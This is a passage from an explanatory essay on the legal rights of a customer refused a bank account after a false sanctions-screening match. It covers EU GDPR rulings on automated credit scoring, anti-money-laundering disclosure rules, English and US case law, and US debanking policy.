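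If software alone made the decision, he can also demand an explanation, give his side and have a person review the case. If none of this works, he can complain to the data protection authority for free or go to court. He can claim compensation if he suffered damage. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a breach of the GDPR alone doesn't entitle someone to compensation, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious.

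### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

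The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. The CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the result. SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

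Such a decision is unlawful unless the customer's contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. If banks nearly always follow the verdict a supplier sells them on whether someone matches a sanctions list, the supplier could therefore be responsible for the decision.

In 2025, the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good.

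The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

If the bank told Petrenko that his name is identical to a listed person's, that their birth dates are one day apart, and that it would have cleared him if he had been born in a different month, he would know that he has to prove he is a different man and could send his passport. Telling him only "your similarity score was 100 and our threshold is 85" would be accurate but nearly useless.

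The bank can't refuse to explain merely because its supplier's software is a trade secret. Under the ruling, the bank must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever that access would reveal a trade secret.

### When an analyst has approved the score

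SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but many banks calculate the score themselves and have an employee approve the result. Neither judgment settles whether that decision is still automated. The CJEU's concern about a missing explanation is weaker here because the bank has access to its own score. But a score can determine the outcome just as fully when the person who approves it works for the bank that calculated it.

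The answer will probably depend on what the employee does. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders followed the score. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A bank that plants wrong refusals in its review queue would have evidence of how often its analysts catch them. If the analysts uphold 90 out of 100, their approval adds very little, and a court would have good reason to treat the score as the decision.

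The distinction should matter less once Article 76(5) of the anti-money-laundering regulation applies. It requires human intervention in every such refusal and also gives the customer a right to an explanation and a challenge, so these rights must be meant to apply even when a person took part. Petrenko can therefore use Article 76(5) whether or not the analyst's review is genuine. If it is genuine, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover him. If it is a formality, the bank has breached Article 76(5) and he can probably rely on the GDPR as well.

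A bank might still avoid the duty by arguing that its analyst assessed the case afresh, so the refusal didn't "result from" the software. Article 76(5) also doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be or who must hear the challenge. A second look by the same analyst, with the same screen and two minutes, would do very little to correct a mistake. However, the right belongs to "the customer", which seems to include companies such as Petrenko's import business, which couldn't use the GDPR because it protects only people.

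### What the bank has to keep secret

Article 76(5) makes an exception for suspicious activity reports. A separate rule, the ban on tipping off, prohibits the bank from telling Petrenko that it has reported him, will report him or is considering it. The United Kingdom and the United States have similar bans, and in the United Kingdom an employee who breaks the ban can go to prison for up to two years. The bans exist because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money and destroy evidence before investigators arrive.

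The ban covers the report and the inquiries behind it, not the whole file. Sanctions lists are public, so telling Petrenko that his name resembles an entry doesn't normally reveal a report. Banks are often more cautious than the ban requires, which is understandable when an employee risks prosecution for disclosing too much and withholding information leads at most to a complaint.

A refusal letter without reasons can also reveal that the bank has reported the applicant. If a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, has reported 100 of them, and explains only the other 900 refusals, anyone who gets a letter without reasons can infer that they were reported. Sending everyone that letter would leave the 900 unreported applicants without an explanation. But if 200 of them also get it for other reasons, such as to protect a fraud control, only one in three of these letters involves a report. It is better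 still to give a specific, true reason unrelated to the report wherever one exists.

Firms also fear that giving reasons will teach criminals how to avoid detection. For some reasons this is plainly right. A launderer could exploit knowing that deposits below a certain sum raise no alert, and the CJEU's suggestion of telling customers what would have changed the result could reveal that threshold. But telling a customer which listed person they were mistaken for gives criminals little help. The man on the list already knows that he is on it, and if he is prepared to forge a birth date, he can do so without the bank's help. So the bank can disclose whom it confused Petrenko with, even if it keeps its transaction rules secret.

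### A letter the bank could send

> Dear Mr Petrenko, we have decided not to open the account you applied for. Our screening software compared your name, date of birth and nationality with a sanctions list and found a person with the same name and a date of birth one day from yours. We cannot tell from the information we have whether you are this person. An employee reviewed the match before we made this decision. To help us tell you apart, please send a certified copy of your passport and a document showing where you were born. An employee who took no part in the first decision will then review your application within ten working days. You may ask for a copy of your personal data and for the correction of any errors. If you disagree with our final answer, you can complain to the data protection authority or the financial ombudsman, whose addresses are below.

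The letter gives no similarity score or threshold and doesn't indicate whether a report exists. The bank could send it in either case, as long as the match really was the reason for the refusal. The bank couldn't use it to hide a suspicion about the 2.4 million euros, because the explanation would then be false.

This bank would do better not to write the letter at all. It had asked for the customer's passport, so it could have compared the passport with the list before refusing him.

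### A Slovenian bank and a US sanctions list

A customer in Slovenia had a harder case than Petrenko, because the US Treasury's sanctions office really had listed him. In 2022 a bank refused him a basic payment account because of the listing. No court had convicted him of the offence behind it, and he was not under UN, EU or Slovenian sanctions. Willkie's *EU Court of Justice rules that banks cannot refuse to open bank* (2026) traces the dispute to 2017, when the bank blocked a payment involving him.

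An Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, criticised the bank in September 2025. Mason Hayes & Curran report that he saw no indication that opening the account would have broken anti-money-laundering rules, or that the bank was unable to carry out enhanced checks instead.

The judgment followed in June 2026 under the invented name Jenec. The CJEU's *Banking services* (2026), a press release on the ruling, explains that a listing by a country outside the EU doesn't automatically bar anyone from having an account. The bank may count the listing as one factor when it assesses the customer individually. The bank may refuse a basic account only if that assessment shows it can't manage the risk with measures proportionate to its nature and size.

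If being on the US list can't justify a refusal by itself, resembling someone on it can't either. But if the other Petrenko is on the EU's own list, the bank must not provide him with funds. It then has to find out who the applicant is, and it has the means to do so.

Petrenko should therefore ask for a basic account if the bank refuses him the one he wants. Any consumer who lives legally in the EU has a right to one, subject to the anti-money-laundering rules. A bank that refuses must generally give the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain, unless disclosure would conflict with those rules, national security or public policy. He could use the account to receive transfers and pay by card, but it is meant for consumers and wouldn't help his business.

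### How much doubt is enough

English courts have considered how sure a firm must be before it acts on a screening result. In November 2021 the owners of a tanker refused to load Russian oil because a screening database linked the shipper, Neftisa, to Mikhail Gutseriev, who was under EU and UK sanctions. Gutseriev had reportedly transferred most of his stake to his brother. The owners didn't know whether he still controlled the company, and they hadn't opened the newspaper article cited in the database. Their contract let them refuse an order that, in their "reasonable judgement", would expose them to sanctions.

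In 2025, the High Court ruled against the owners in *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd*. The judge found nothing in the screening reports to show that Gutseriev controlled Neftisa at the time, and considered the rest speculation. Mason Hayes & Curran used the ruling to warn firms that a screening alert is only a starting point. That advice is still sensible, but the case no longer supports it.

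In *Tonzip Maritime (Singapore) PTE Ltd v 2 Rivers PTE Ltd* (2026), all three Court of Appeal judges decided for the owners. The owners needed only a reasonable belief that there was a real risk, not proof of control, and they could rely on the database reports to form that belief. The judges left open whether a careless process could ever undermine an otherwise reasonable decision. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in October (*Tonzip Maritime (Singapore) Pte Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd*, 2026).

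This doesn't give banks a general right to refuse people just because of an alert. The judges were interpreting a clause in a contract between two companies, and the link to Gutseriev was real. Coldrick, who was one of the owners' barristers, stresses in *Sanctions and risk avoidance clauses in the Court of Appeal* that the owners had to decide quickly and knew less than the other side about who controlled Neftisa. A bank that has Petrenko's passport is in a far better position than the owners were.

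The case does suggest that customers should send evidence that doesn't depend on their own word. The other side produced opinions from two international law firms, but the lawyers had assumed that what Neftisa told them was true, and the Court of Appeal gave the opinions little weight. A birth certificate from a public registry will probably help Petrenko more than a lawyer's letter repeating his own account.

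### TransUnion and the 8,185 people

Americans have no general right to an explanation when a bank refuses them an account, but they do have rights over the files that credit reporting agencies keep on them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided who can sue over a false sanctions match in such a file.

When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, the dealer ordered his credit report from TransUnion. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on the US sanctions list. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although it had his birth date. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert. It told him about the alert in a separate letter, but left out the required summary of his rights.

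He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them had no right to sue for damages in federal court. The Court found concrete harm only to the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to potential lenders and other businesses. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter that someone writes and then leaves in a drawer.

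Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the dissenters, argued that Congress had given each person a right to an accurate file and that TransUnion had violated it. I think the dissent has the better of this as a matter of deterrence, 

since an agency that pays only for the false alerts it sends out has less reason to check the others. The majority's rule does at least fit Petrenko's situation, because he can point to an actual refusal. But the law on credit files generally doesn't cover a bank's own screening, so in the United States he might still have no claim.

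### The American campaign against account closures

The US government has taken up account closures for a different reason. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which means restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. According to Gibson Dunn, the order directed regulators to identify banks that had done this, take remedial action, including fines, and refer certain cases to the Attorney General. In June 2026 news outlets reported that federal prosecutors in Washington had subpoenaed several of the largest banks, asking who had lost accounts for political reasons and why.

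Supporters of the order argue that nobody can run a business or a household without a bank account, so banks shouldn't be able to close one over a customer's opinions. They add that the customer often can't find out the reason, which makes abuse hard to prove. Banks' trade associations agree that customers should have fair access, but they blame regulators for much of the problem. They say banks close accounts because regulators punish them for keeping risky ones, and can't defend a closure in public because suspicious activity reports are secret.

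Critics worry that the government will choose which closures to investigate based on its politics. A bank that expects a subpoena after closing an account may also keep a customer it ought to drop. Bank of America kept a car auction customer with more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases, and FinCEN's findings against the bank show how expensive that can be. Both sides have a point, and FinCEN's proposal to stop punishing isolated failures might relieve some pressure on banks to close accounts defensively.

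The order would do little for Petrenko, even if he lived in the United States, because it concerns banks' motives. His bank confused him with someone else and didn't bother to check. It has no objection to his opinions or his trade.

British rules generally require payment firms to give 90 days' notice before closing an account and to explain the reason in enough detail for the customer to understand it. The rules apply to contracts made since 28 April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime, and do not protect applicants.
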